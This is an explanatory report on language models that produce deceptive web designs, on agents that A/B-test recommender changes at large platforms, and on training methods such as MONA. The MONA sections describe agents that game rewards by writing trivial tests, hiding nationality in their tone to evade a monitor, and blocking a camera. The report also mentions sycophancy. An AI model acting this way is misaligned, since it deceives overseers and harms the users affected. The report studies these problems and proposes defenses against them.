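The study had no comparison group that asked for two rounds of changes unrelated to sales, so some deceptive designs may have appeared only because the pages got longer. It also counted a prominent button and an invented review as one deceptive design each, though the invented review is much harder to defend. A short check with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested the problem was not limited to ChatGPT.

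### Newer models with explicit business goals

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, ran a larger test with the comparison Krauß and colleagues lacked. They used four newer models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) to make 1,080 parts of shopping sites, such as carts, search panels and membership forms. The basic prompt told the model to act as an expert web developer, make the part resemble a real shopping site, and explain its design. They tested this prompt alone, with nine business goals added, and with seven usability rules added. The business goals included maximizing conversion, time on site and returning visitors, which closely match the metrics companies use in A/B tests.

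In a follow-up with Gemini and DeepSeek, the researchers tried three prompts intended to prevent deceptive designs. The table shows the share of parts with at least one deceptive design:

| Added to the prompt | 15 kinds of part, four models | Six kinds of part, two models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Nine business goals | 68.3% | – |
| Seven usability rules | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| An instruction to avoid deceptive designs | – | 48.6% |
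| A definition of deceptive designs to avoid | – | 45.8% |
| Twelve human values, such as privacy and autonomy | – | 38.9% |

The increase with business goals is statistically significant, but the reduction with usability rules is not. The differences in the last column, taken together, are also not significant. The prompt about human values halved Gemini's count, from 22 of 36 parts to 11, but DeepSeek's count was 17 with or without it.

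The rates depend heavily on what counts as deceptive. The most common kind, with 226 cases, was using color to influence people. The researchers often identified it from the model's own explanation, so a red button counted if the model had chosen red to create urgency. Another 114 cases involved missing information, such as a sign-up form that didn't explain how the shop would use an email address. On a real site, that explanation might appear elsewhere on the page. More serious cases included sign-up windows with no way to close them and a cancellation page that offered only to pause the membership.

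Neither study measured whether the designs worked on shoppers. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested other deceptive designs in 700 web tasks and found that they steered people to the intended outcome 31% of the time on average. This suggests such designs can work, but a red button may have much less effect than the average design tested.

### Habits learned from the web

Krauß and colleagues suggest that models repeat what is in their training data. An earlier survey of 11,000 shopping sites found deceptive designs on at least 11.1% of them, and the web is full of advice on using urgency and reviews to sell. But copying doesn't explain everything, since pressure tactics such as low-stock messages made up 91% of the deceptive designs in that survey and only 14% of those that Chen and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from Chen and colleagues' method, because there is little reason to add customer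 reviews to a search panel. ChatGPT used far more of these tactics when it built whole pages.

In both experiments, the designs came from the request and what the models had already learned. Neither experiment trained a model on sales. No shoppers saw the pages, so there were no purchases to reward, and the models' weights did not change.

The models designed differently when a business goal gave them a reason to influence shoppers, but this may not be outcome-steering. ChatGPT explained that a large sales figure could prompt people to buy because they are "often guided by what others buy". A model could repeat this common marketing advice whenever a prompt mentions sales, without predicting how the shop's customers would react. Neither study included the test from the checkout example, which is to tell the model that urgency drives these customers away.

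Training on sales could reinforce these habits. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already produces at least occasionally, and these models often produce deceptive designs. In the larger study, 95.8% of membership sign-up forms contained at least one. If a company asked for ten such forms, and each independently had that chance of containing a deceptive design, there would be a 65% chance that all ten contained at least one. The company would then have no clean form to choose in an A/B test. Even if it had one, it could still reject that form for bringing in fewer members, as Amazon allegedly did with clearer Prime pages.

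## AI agents that write and test changes to live products

Agents at several large platforms now write changes to a live product and, unlike the models that built shop pages on request, use the results of tests on real users to choose the next change. One of the most detailed accounts, *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes how agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model revise the software that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page.

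### Two loops at YouTube

YouTube ranks these videos with a neural network that learns from logs of what users did. Training it requires choosing an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights), an architecture (how the network's parts connect) and a reward (the formula that turns users' actions into the number the network learns to predict). Engineers used to revise these choices by hand, but the agents now do most of that work.

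The task has two levels, because nobody can judge a set of choices until a network has trained on it. Let Φ stand for the choices and θ for the network's weights. At the lower level, training finds

θ*(Φ) = the weights with the lowest error on past data, given Φ.

At the upper level, the agents look for

Φ* = the choices that make *M*(θ*(Φ)) as high as possible, within limits on cost,

where *M* stands for the live metrics YouTube cares about. Computers solve the lower level in hours. The upper level needs real users, whose reactions take days or weeks to arrive. The two levels can also conflict. If the reward is a poor one, a network can get better at predicting it while users get worse recommendations.

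An "offline agent" runs the fast loop. It activates every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs and score the results on past data. It works in three separate roles, one each for the optimizer, the architecture and the reward, and a typical edit changes about ten lines of a thousand-line file. The team split the work this way because an agent that saw too much code at once began to make things up.

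An "online agent" runs the slow loop once a day. It ranks the candidates, sends the best ones to live A/B tests, ends tests of candidates that have dropped in the ranking, and collects the live metrics.

Both agents work from a shared Experiment Journal, which lists every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. The offline agent can therefore avoid ideas that looked good on past data but failed with users. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of the agent on the optimizer task, and the one without any history did worst. The agent also tended to propose tiny steps, such as a learning rate of 0.11 after one of 0.1, until the prompt included an instruction to balance safe changes with inventive ones.

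The prompts list the live metrics in order of importance. The online agent's prompt also contains guardrails, such as a limit of 1% on how much a certain metric may rise. A language model can fail to follow such an instruction, and Wang and colleagues describe no separate program that enforces it.

### An agent that rewrites another system's reward

In two of its roles, the offline agent helps the network predict the existing reward more accurately. In the third, it changes what the network is trying to achieve:

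1. The agent writes database queries and runs them on user logs to look for patterns. One example is the hypothesis that people spend longer watching videos that get shared.
2. It writes a new reward formula based on what it found.
3. The system trains a copy of the ranking network on that formula.
4. The agent scores the copy by how well its predictions match a behavior the company wants, such as long watches.
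5. The online agent can then choose the copy for a live test.

The fourth step needs a separate metric because prediction errors aren't comparable across rewards. A network that only has to predict clicks will make smaller errors than one that has to predict clicks and satisfaction, so choosing the smallest error would favor the reward that is easiest to predict. But the separate metric in this example also measures engagement, so a reward can do well on it by favoring whatever keeps people watching.

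Log patterns also don't show why people behave as they do. People may share videos because they enjoyed them, in which case rewarding shares would promote enjoyable videos, but they may also share videos to mock them. A live test shows whether the new reward raises the metric, but not why people share videos.

The formula that YouTube launched multiplies the old reward by a new factor:

old reward = (*A* + *B*) × *C*

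new reward = *N* × (*A* + *B*) × *C*

Wang and colleagues say that *N* reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. They blank out the details, but the outline they print has the form

*N* = max(floor, 1 − *x*/*k*),

so the reward shrinks as some logged quantity *x* grows, down to a minimum. Suppose *x* is the number of minutes since the viewer last touched the screen, *k* is 60 and the floor is 0.2. A video that plays 6 minutes after the last touch keeps 90% of its reward, and one that plays after 54 minutes keeps 20%. The network would then learn not to bother with videos that play to someone who has fallen asleep. It would also learn to prefer a video that people argue about in the comments to a concert they watch without moving.

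Whichever of these effects dominates, the agent influences users indirectly. It forms a general hypothesis about people and writes it into the reward, and the network learns from the logs which videos to show each person. Wang and colleagues say this lets the agent "redefine the business logic of success". Editing a few lines of the reward can therefore affect every ranking the network makes.

In another case, the agents adjusted four numbers in an existing reward without any offline score, so live results were the only feedback. In two weeks, they found a combination that improved both of YouTube's main metrics, which engineers had failed to do over several months. A simple numerical search might also have found it, but Wang and colleagues don't report trying one.

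### Small gains from many experiments

The new reward formula raised the YouTube-level metric by 0.05% (95% confidence interval: 0.02% to 0.08%). It raised the surface-level metric, which covers only the part of YouTube the agents were working on, by 0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%).

Only a huge product can measure effects this small. If people's use of a site varies so much that the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard rule for sample sizes gives

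16 × 1² / 0.0005² = 64 million users

per variant to detect a change of 0.05%. An agent at a smaller company would be reading mostly noise.

Wang and colleagues don't name either metric. They describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction, but the signals they mention include watch time, retention and survey answers. A 0.05% increase in survey satisfaction would mean something quite different from the same increase in watch time.

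The agents made seven changes on the main surface. Six significantly raised the metric for that surface, but only four significantly raised the metric for YouTube as a whole. One change to the architecture raised the surface metric by 0.12%, while the estimated effect on the YouTube-wide metric was −0.02%. The surface may have drawn viewers away from other parts of YouTube, or its gain may have been too small to show up in the total.

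On the YouTube-level metric, the agents' changes beat an average of 64% of the launches that people had made through the usual process over six months. On the surface-level metric, they beat 73%. Agents only as good as the engineers would beat about 50%, so the typical agent change was somewhat better. The number of experiments increased much more, from between one and ten a week to about a hundred. The language model cost about $20,000 for six months.

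Running more experiments also produces more results that look good by chance. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the hundred weekly experiments involved live users or how many live tests failed, so it is hard to say how much luck contributed to the published gains.

People still supplied the initial research idea and reviewed the final metrics. That review can stop a launch with bad numbers, but the reviewer sees the same kind of numbers that the agents were prompted to improve. To find a harm that no metric records, someone would have to read the new reward formula and consider which videos it would favor.

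### Four agents with different permissions

Other companies have drawn the line between agent and engineer elsewhere. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gives its agent wide freedom to choose and adjust strategies for recommending products. *A/B Agent* describes how the agent scores each live test:

*U* = Σ *w*ⱼ*ρ*ⱼΔ*y*ⱼ − *λ* Σ *w*ₖ max(0, −*ρ*ₖΔ*y*ₖ)

The first sum adds the changes in core metrics such as sales, each multiplied by the metric's importance *w* and by *ρ*, the confidence in the measurement, from 0 to 1. The second sum is a penalty for guardrail metrics that fell, and *λ* sets its size. Guardrail metrics that rose have no effect.

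Suppose a strategy raises sales by 4% with a confidence of 0.9 and lowers watch time by 0.5% with a confidence of 0.3. If both weights are 1 and *λ* is 3, the score is 3.6 − 3 × 0.15 = 3.15. If the agent were certain of the fall in watch time, the score would be 3.6 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.1. A harm therefore lowers the score less when the test measures it poorly, even though the true harm could be larger than the measured one. Discounting for uncertainty is sensible for gains but makes the agent less cautious about harms. Before any live test, Kuaishou also rejects strategies that violate critical constraints.

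The agent tried five strategies in eight days, each on 10% of traffic. The last one raised the value of cart sales by 4.829% (confidence interval 2.38% to 7.27%). A human expert raised it by 2.679% (−0.22% to 5.58%) after ten rounds over 14 days. If the two tests were independent, the agent's lead of 2.15 percentage points is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Picking the best of five strategies also makes it more likely that the winner's result was partly luck.

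Some of the extra sales may have come from elsewhere in the app. Sales across the whole platform rose by 0.188%, but the interval, −0.38% to 0.76%, includes zero. The number of orders rose by about 1%, which could also be due to chance. If these estimates are right, people mainly spent more per order.

At NetEase, a Chinese games company, an AI agent rewrites a recommender's code, but engineers choose which changes to test on users. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how the system reads research papers, has several AI roles debate proposals, edits permitted parts of the code and tests the result on past data. A separate review approves each launch. The system completed 1,586 evaluations in two feeds of the company's gaming community app. Nine launch records show gains, mostly between 1% and 2% in total viewing time, but the records have no confidence intervals, and the number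 of candidates that failed in live tests is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in how their system accumulates improvements. If a change beats the current code by a set margin in a single offline run, it becomes the baseline for later changes. In one feed, 4.7% of changes beat the baseline by at least 0.001. If repeated runs of identical code varied with a standard deviation of 0.0006, about 4.8% of useless changes would pass by chance. Nobody had measured the actual variation, so the system could have been accepting useless changes while its record showed steady progress. The researchers call this risk the "KEEP ratchet". Because people control live testing, the researchers expect the flaw mainly to waste experiments.

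Meta's agent affects users directly, but it has few options. In *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model divides a fixed budget among the sources that supply candidate videos. The prompt tells the model to choose from a permitted set and "not invent actions", and a separate program corrects any plan that exceeds the budget. Every three days, the system applies a new plan to the live recommender under human supervision.

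The first plan slightly increased watch time, but the second went too far and had no measurable effect. The agent then refined its plan over several more cycles, and the version Meta deployed raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%. The test covered millions of users, but Azhar and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The agent later made separate plans for different groups, and sessions among new users with little viewing history rose by 0.23%. Meta intends to gradually replace human supervision with automatic limits.

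*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a system at Tencent in which agents follow preset procedures and make choices, such as which data table to refresh, only at fixed points. When a training run fails, the agent sends staff a card with a diagnosis and a proposed fix, which someone has to approve. If the agent's confidence is below 0.4, the approve button is disabled. In one part of the business, staff ask the agent what would happen if they gave a product more weight in the ranking. The agent recalculates the day's rankings, and staff decide whether to make the change.

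Ao and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this system is weak. They tried the approval cards in only 16 runs with test accounts. They report increases of 10% to 31% in revenue per thousand impressions, but only for four of seven customer groups and without confidence intervals for each group.

| System | What the agent may change | Who approves a release | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
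| YouTube | Optimizer, architecture and reward | People, after reviewing the metrics | Live tests with intervals, but unnamed metrics |
| A/B Agent | Ranking strategies and their settings | Experts can block risks to the system, but don't judge the benefit | Live tests with intervals, but an uncertain lead over the expert |
| AutoLR | Permitted parts of the model's code | Engineers choose live tests, and a review approves launches | Nine launches without intervals |
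| CORAL | Shares of a fixed budget or preset service levels | The agent applies changes under supervision | Large live tests without intervals |
| RecSys Factory | Choices within preset procedures | Staff | A small pilot and selected group results |

Meta limits what its agent can do and lets it act quickly, while YouTube allows much broader changes and relies on people to check the results. Kuaishou gives its agent broad options with little human review of its choices, so the agent's scoring formula matters more.

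### Prompted with a metric or trained on it

In these five systems, the language model gets the metric from its instructions. The systems store what the agents learn from users in journals, strategy libraries and other records that the model reads before its next decision. None of the five papers describes training the language model on the test results.

The argument that rewarding AI on metrics produces systems that steer users is about training. The agents at YouTube and Kuaishou try to improve user metrics but aren't trained on them. Cursor's model is trained on how people use it, but it doesn't run experiments on the customers of the software it writes. No published system appears to train a coding model on user metrics from the software the model writes, though a company could be doing this without publishing it.

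Some systems come close in name or method. *RLPF* (2026) trains a coding model on "performance feedback", meaning how fast the program runs. *WebGen-R1* (2026) trains a model by rewarding it for building websites that work and look good, but doesn't measure what visitors do. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) grades trained agents on the business return of simulated stores, but the agents run the stores rather than program them, and the customers aren't real.

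The nearest case is another Kuaishou system, described in *AgentX* (2026), whose agents propose, program and test changes to the company's recommenders. After each round, the system rewrites the agents' prompts based on the record of what happened, and it adopts a new prompt only after comparing it with the old one on replayed tasks. Live results thus change the agents' standing instructions as well as their notes. The team also says that the records serve as training data for its foundation models. If this includes training on which changes raised the metrics, the company would be using live results to train models as well as to prompt them.

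One practical reason companies haven't obviously crossed it is that experiments produce too little feedback. A hundred experiments a week produce about 5,200 results a year, each noisy and late, while Cursor's Tab model gets far more reactions than that in a single day. *A/B Agent* also argues that live feedback is too sparse and slow for conventional reinforcement learning.

A company could get around this by training a reward model to predict test results. Kuaishou already uses something similar to evaluate strategies. It asked another language model to score written strategies and compared the scores with live results. When one strategy had raised the core metric and another had lowered it, the successful one scored higher for technical correctness about 88% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many strategies this figure covers, and the model may have been recognizing bad engineering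 rather than predicting users' reactions. Still, a company could use a score like this to reward thousands of code changes an hour without showing any of them to users. The coding model would then learn to exploit the score's errors about people, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye.

Whether a metric is in an agent's prompt or its training affects how easily a company can change the agent's goal. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes an agent that edits a recommender's trained weights directly. When its target covered all kinds of engagement, live tests with about 10 million users per group showed more people opening items for a closer look, but the number of items they saved sometimes fell. The researchers then made saves the target, and the agent searched the same set of weights for edits that would increase them. A prompted agent stops pursuing an old metric as soon as someone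 replaces it, whereas a model trained for years on sales might keep writing urgent messages after its instructions had changed.

A different disadvantage of prompting is that it needs so little preparation. In an afternoon, a company can set up a capable model to improve a user metric, without collecting any training examples. The model has already been trained on published advice about persuasion, and the journal gives it a record of which parts of that advice work on the company's users.

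### Steerers or search tools

These agents can arguably be called outcome-steerers because of how they choose changes. They are prompted to propose changes that will raise metrics of user behavior. YouTube's agent has to explain why each proposal might help, and in its reward role it starts from a hypothesis about what people do. Meta's agent changed its plan after seeing that the previous one had failed. Blind selection made websites more persuasive before AI wrote any code, but these agents go further by using expected effects to decide what to test.

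However, the agents' expectations are often wrong, and much of their success comes from testing. At Kuaishou, three AgentX agents turned 374 ideas into ten changes fit to launch, fewer than 3%. Some of the others may have failed for technical reasons, but an agent that understood users well would need fewer attempts. *RecHarness* (2026) argues that language models waste many trials when they choose freely where to search, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose for them. Many successful changes also had nothing to do with psychology. For example, YouTube's agents improved results with a different optimizer, which made the network a better predictor without changing its goal.

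The tests are also short. Kuaishou's agent spent one or two days on each strategy, and Meta's agent revises its plan every three days. The agent in *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), which tunes shopping results to increase sales, was tested for seven days with its final settings. These agents would get little credit for a strategy that changes what people want over several months. But they build on their earlier changes, so a product could still change a lot through a series of steps that each improve results within days.

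For the same reason, small effects are not very reassuring. If YouTube's agents found one improvement of 0.05% every week and the gains lasted, the metric would rise by 2.6% in a year. Restricting agents to a narrow set of edits is a better safeguard, if those edits have narrow effects. Moving a budget between video sources probably has narrow effects. Rewriting the reward has broad ones, because the ranking network will be trained to use any pattern in users' behavior that satisfies the new formula, including patterns the agent never considered.

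"Search tool" therefore describes most of what these agents do. The reward role at YouTube comes closest to outcome-steering, but the published evidence doesn't establish that the agent chooses a reward because it predicts how users will respond. It might be trying combinations of popular signals until one passes the test. Wang and colleagues showed that the agent's proposals improve when it can read the journal, but they measured this on the optimizer, using prediction error, which doesn't require users to react to the change.

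Someone with access to the system could run the same comparison on the reward role offline. They would give the agent two journals that differ only in the live results, with rewards for active engagement raising the metric in one and driving people away in the other. An agent that merely combines popular signals would propose similar formulas in both cases. If the agent dropped active engagement from its formula after reading the second journal, and also avoided other rewards likely to annoy the same viewers, it would be predicting how people respond.

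## Ways to avoid rewarding influence over users

To keep an AI agent from gaining by influencing users, a company can change the agent's reward, limit what the agent may edit, check changes before launching them, or follow rules, either its own or a government's. For example, an agent might redesign an online newspaper's subscription page, where 6% of visitors subscribe.

### Scoring the work or its results

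An outcome-based reward depends on what happens after the agent acts, such as how many visitors subscribe, while a process-based reward depends on the work itself and the reasoning behind it. Before any visitor sees the page, a reviewer might read that the agent removed the phone number field because the newspaper never calls anyone, and give that change a high score. If she reads that the agent added a countdown to keep visitors from stopping to compare prices, she might give that change a low score.

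An agent that can argue for its action before the overseer scores it could learn to offer better excuses, such as that the countdown "helps visitors keep track of the offer". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that allowing such arguments can make this kind of reward hacking more likely.

Scoring every step also doesn't remove the incentive to plan around the scores, because ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. If the agent first writes a checklist for a good subscription page and then designs the page, it can get more reward by writing a checklist that any page would satisfy.

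### Approval without later rewards

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing the checklist.
2. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the job, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to this estimate and any immediate reward.
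4. Rewards from later steps have no effect on the score of this one.

If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, ordinary training scores the first step by

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

and MONA scores it by

*r*₁ + *A*₁,

where *A*₁ is the overseer's estimate. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but the training rewards only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set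 of thorough tests. The MONA agent earned less reward and wrote better code. The setting was less natural because the researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

In another setting, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality,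 and it scored about as well as anyone could without that information.

The remaining setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and pushed in both boxes for extra reward, but the MONA agent did not. With less accurate estimates from the overseer, however, the MONA agent needed to plan further ahead to do the job well, so a company with poor overseers may have to accept some of the risk that MONA removes.

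MONA also has a drawback when the overseers are good, because an agent won't learn a strategy that works for reasons they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because people can probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm.

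### Why a short horizon is not enough

Ignoring later rewards would do little to protect the newspaper's visitors, because the reward for a single edit can be eight weeks of sign-ups. MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy in chatbots as an example.

Visitors' protection would come from MONA's other rule, that approval must not depend on observed consequences. The researchers tested breaking this rule in the loan setting by replacing the overseer's estimate with the result that a fixed copy of the decision-making model got from the rewritten application. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone, even though its training still ignored later rewards.

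Rewarding an agent on predicted consequences can have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who sets up a prediction market to estimate how well a loan application will do. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will predict a high reward, and the overseer will pass that reward on to the agent without knowing why it is high. The newspaper would face this problem if it trained a reward model on its past A/B tests and used the model for approval. The model would give a countdown a high score because visitors respond to countdowns.

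### Leaving out part of the effect

A company may want to keep rewarding an AI for sign-ups, but not for those it gets by rushing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a reward that leaves out any gain made through a chosen route. The paper calls whatever lies on that route "delicate", meaning that its proper state is hard to specify and that deliberately changing it can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are one example.

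In the simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in so it can take the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

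In symbols, the reward for an action *a* is

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*₀)),

where *U* is the usual score, *a*₀ is a default action such as leaving the page alone, and *Z*(*a*₀) is the state that the delicate thing would have been in after the default action. Suppose the newspaper's agent shortens the form and adds a countdown, and sign-ups rise from 6% to 7.5%. If 6.4% would have subscribed on the new page while feeling no more rushed than on the old one, the agent's reward is 0.4 points instead of 1.5.

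The 6.4% is hard to find because no A/B test can show visitors the new page and leave their feelings as the old page would have left them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that for effects lasting more than one step, experiments can't identify the quantity without further assumptions, so a company would have to simulate it. The newspaper could approximate the 6.4% by testing the short form without the countdown. That works only when someone already knows which part of the page makes people feel rushed, and it fails for a headline that both informs and alarms them.

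The method also doesn't prevent an agent from changing users as a side effect. A penalty on preference shifts, like the one in the earlier simulation of users' tastes, discourages such changes, while a path-specific reward only removes the reward for them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. Users' interests drifted less than under the usual training, and the recommender stayed about as accurate. The earlier remedy of moving learners between copies of the site reduced the drift at first but led to more of it by the end. Some drift remained under every method, even with random recommendations.

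The researchers therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate thing is "stable", meaning that an agent with no reason to change it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. A hurried visitor's understanding of a renewal clause is probably less stable.

### The subscription page under each reward

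The table compares the rewards for five changes to the newspaper's page. The path-specific reward leaves out how rushed visitors feel, what they believe about the price, and how much they want the newspaper.

| Change | A/B test result | Approval before the test | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a needless form field | Reward if sign-ups rise | Reward | Reward if sign-ups rise |
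| Add a false countdown | Reward if sign-ups rise | None, if the reviewer checks it | None for sign-ups due to haste |
| Put the price and renewal date by the button | Penalty if sign-ups fall | Reward | None, and no penalty |
| Add free articles that make visitors want more | Reward if sign-ups rise | Reward, if the reviewer expects it to help | None |
| Use a plain headline whose success surprises everyone | Reward | Little or none | Reward, unless it works through the three exclusions |

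If the old page leaves some visitors thinking the first month is free, showing the price clearly will reduce sign-ups, and the A/B test will count that as a loss. The FTC alleges that this happened with clearer Prime pages at Amazon. The path-specific reward is calculated as if visitors still believed what the old page led them to believe about the price, so it doesn't penalize the clearer page. The agent still has no reason to add the price, so someone must require it.

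Approval before the test gives up the most. Bing's longer ad headline would have earned an agent little, because nobody expected much from it.

The path-specific reward excludes improvements that work by changing people in ways they would welcome. If a visitor reads three free articles and finds that she likes the newspaper, the agent gets no reward because her desire has changed. If the company stops excluding changes in desire, it will reward the free articles again, but it will also reward a message saying that everyone else in town already subscribes.

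### How launch decisions bring the metric back

Companies could combine these approaches by rewarding the agent on approval alone and using A/B tests only to decide what to launch. The metric can still affect training, because launched changes are an obvious source of examples of good work to train on.

Suppose reviewers approve, without objections, 50 plain changes and 50 urgent ones that mention a genuine deadline. In A/B tests, 10% of the plain changes and 20% of the urgent ones win, so the company launches 5 plain changes and 10 urgent ones. It then trains the next version of the agent to write changes like those it launched, and the next batch has two urgent changes for every plain one. After the same tests, the ratio among launched changes is four to one, and after a third round it is eight to one.

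Nobody rewarded the agent for sign-ups, and each reviewer judged each change honestly. But training reinforced the kinds of changes that did well in the tests, much like the outer loop that made myopic programs cooperate in Krueger and colleagues' game. Training the reviewing model on launched changes has the same effect, because its approval gradually comes to predict test results.

The company can weaken this loop by recording the reviewers' scores before each test and training on all of them, including the scores for changes that lost. The metric will still have some influence, because reviewers who follow the results will learn that deadlines win and may start to think of them as good design. Hiding the results from reviewers would prevent this, but then they would never find out which of their beliefs about visitors were wrong.

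### Limiting what the agent may edit

The newspaper can also lock parts of the page. It might let the agent change the form, layout and loading speed, but not the price, the renewal terms, the link for declining, or any claim about deadlines. An ordinary program can enforce this by rejecting edits to the locked parts, so the restriction doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

Locking the text of the renewal terms doesn't stop the agent from making them harder to notice. It could move them below the part of the page that most visitors read, or surround them with brighter elements. The company could lock positions and colors too, but each lock also rules out some improvements. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about limiting agents to low-risk actions, which works mainly where people already know which actions are risky. A page can mislead in many ways that nobody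 has listed, and a search through thousands of variants is likely to find some of them.

### What a reviewer can detect

A reviewer who sees only metrics can catch broken pages, logging errors and any harm that a guardrail metric measures precisely enough. She may also notice suspicious combinations. Suppose 10,000 visitors see each version of the newspaper's page:

| | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
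| Subscribed | 600 | 750 |
| Canceled within a week | 48 | 90 |

The new page has 150 more subscribers and 42 more cancellations. If the other subscribers canceled at the old rate of 8%, then 28% of the additional subscribers left within a week. They may have subscribed by mistake or decided they didn't want the newspaper, and the reviewer can't tell which from these numbers.

A reviewer who opened the page could spot the countdown in seconds and ask whether the offer really ends. But YouTube's agents ran a hundred experiments a week, and at that rate she would have little time for each. Reviewing one change at a time, she could also miss a problem that builds up over many. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the law should count "cumulative or cross-step friction" when a product makes refusing harder than accepting.

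Reading the agent's work closely may not be enough either. In the loan experiment, the monitor had access to everything the agent wrote but still missed the nationality hidden in its tone. The researchers found the hidden signal by changing the nationality and comparing the results. Automatic filters had a similar weakness in the simulations of chatbots trained on user ratings.

Review also helps only if reviewers' doubts can stop a launch. At OpenAI, testers had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but the company launched it anyway. The newspaper could ask its reviewers to record their judgment of the page before they see the sign-up numbers, and require a written answer to any objection.

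### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists models that pursue the wrong objective as one of three broad categories of risk. OpenAI includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" in a summary of the document's principles, and notes that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, the company also said that behavior like the update's raises safety concerns, including emotional over-reliance.

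In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and ranks ethical behavior, including honesty, above helpfulness to the businesses and people who use Claude. The constitution also describes commercial success as a way to fund research and gain influence over the industry, so the company has its own reasons to want people to keep using Claude. In a post about emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic says it wants to avoid AI that exploits people's emotions "to increase engagement or revenue at the expense of human well-being", whether because of the AI's training or its maker's business incentives. Another Anthropic post says Claude should avoid "fostering excessive engagement" and describes sycophancy as a metric the company already uses to check this.

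These statements mostly concern the people talking to the model. When the newspaper asks a model to write a subscription page, the user is the newspaper, not its visitors. Anthropic's ranking of honesty above helpfulness could still lead Claude to refuse to write a false countdown. But a model could follow all of these principles and write an honest page that wins its A/B test because visitors misread it. The principles also can't control what a company does with the results, including training its own model on them.

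### EU law and designs that nobody intended

European law reaches further, because much of it concerns how a design affects people rather than why a company chose it. This matters for automated testing because if an agent proposes hundreds of layouts and the platform launches the one with the most sign-ups, that layout may have been chosen without any employee meaning to deceive anyone.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Could it reach an unintended deceptive design? |
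|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Anyone selling to consumers in the EU | Yes, if the design is likely to mislead or unduly pressure them |
| Digital Services Act, ban on deceptive interfaces | Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks | Yes, but only where consumer and data protection law don't already apply |
| Digital Services Act, systemic risk | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, because they must assess and reduce the risks of their design |
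| AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | Providers and users of AI systems | Uncertain |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Anyone selling to consumers in the EU | Yes, as drafted |

The newspaper's page would fall mainly under the 2005 directive. The Digital Services Act has a newer ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, calls the ban's scope "quite limited" because it excludes practices that the older laws cover. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on the act, considers the boundary between the two laws unclear.

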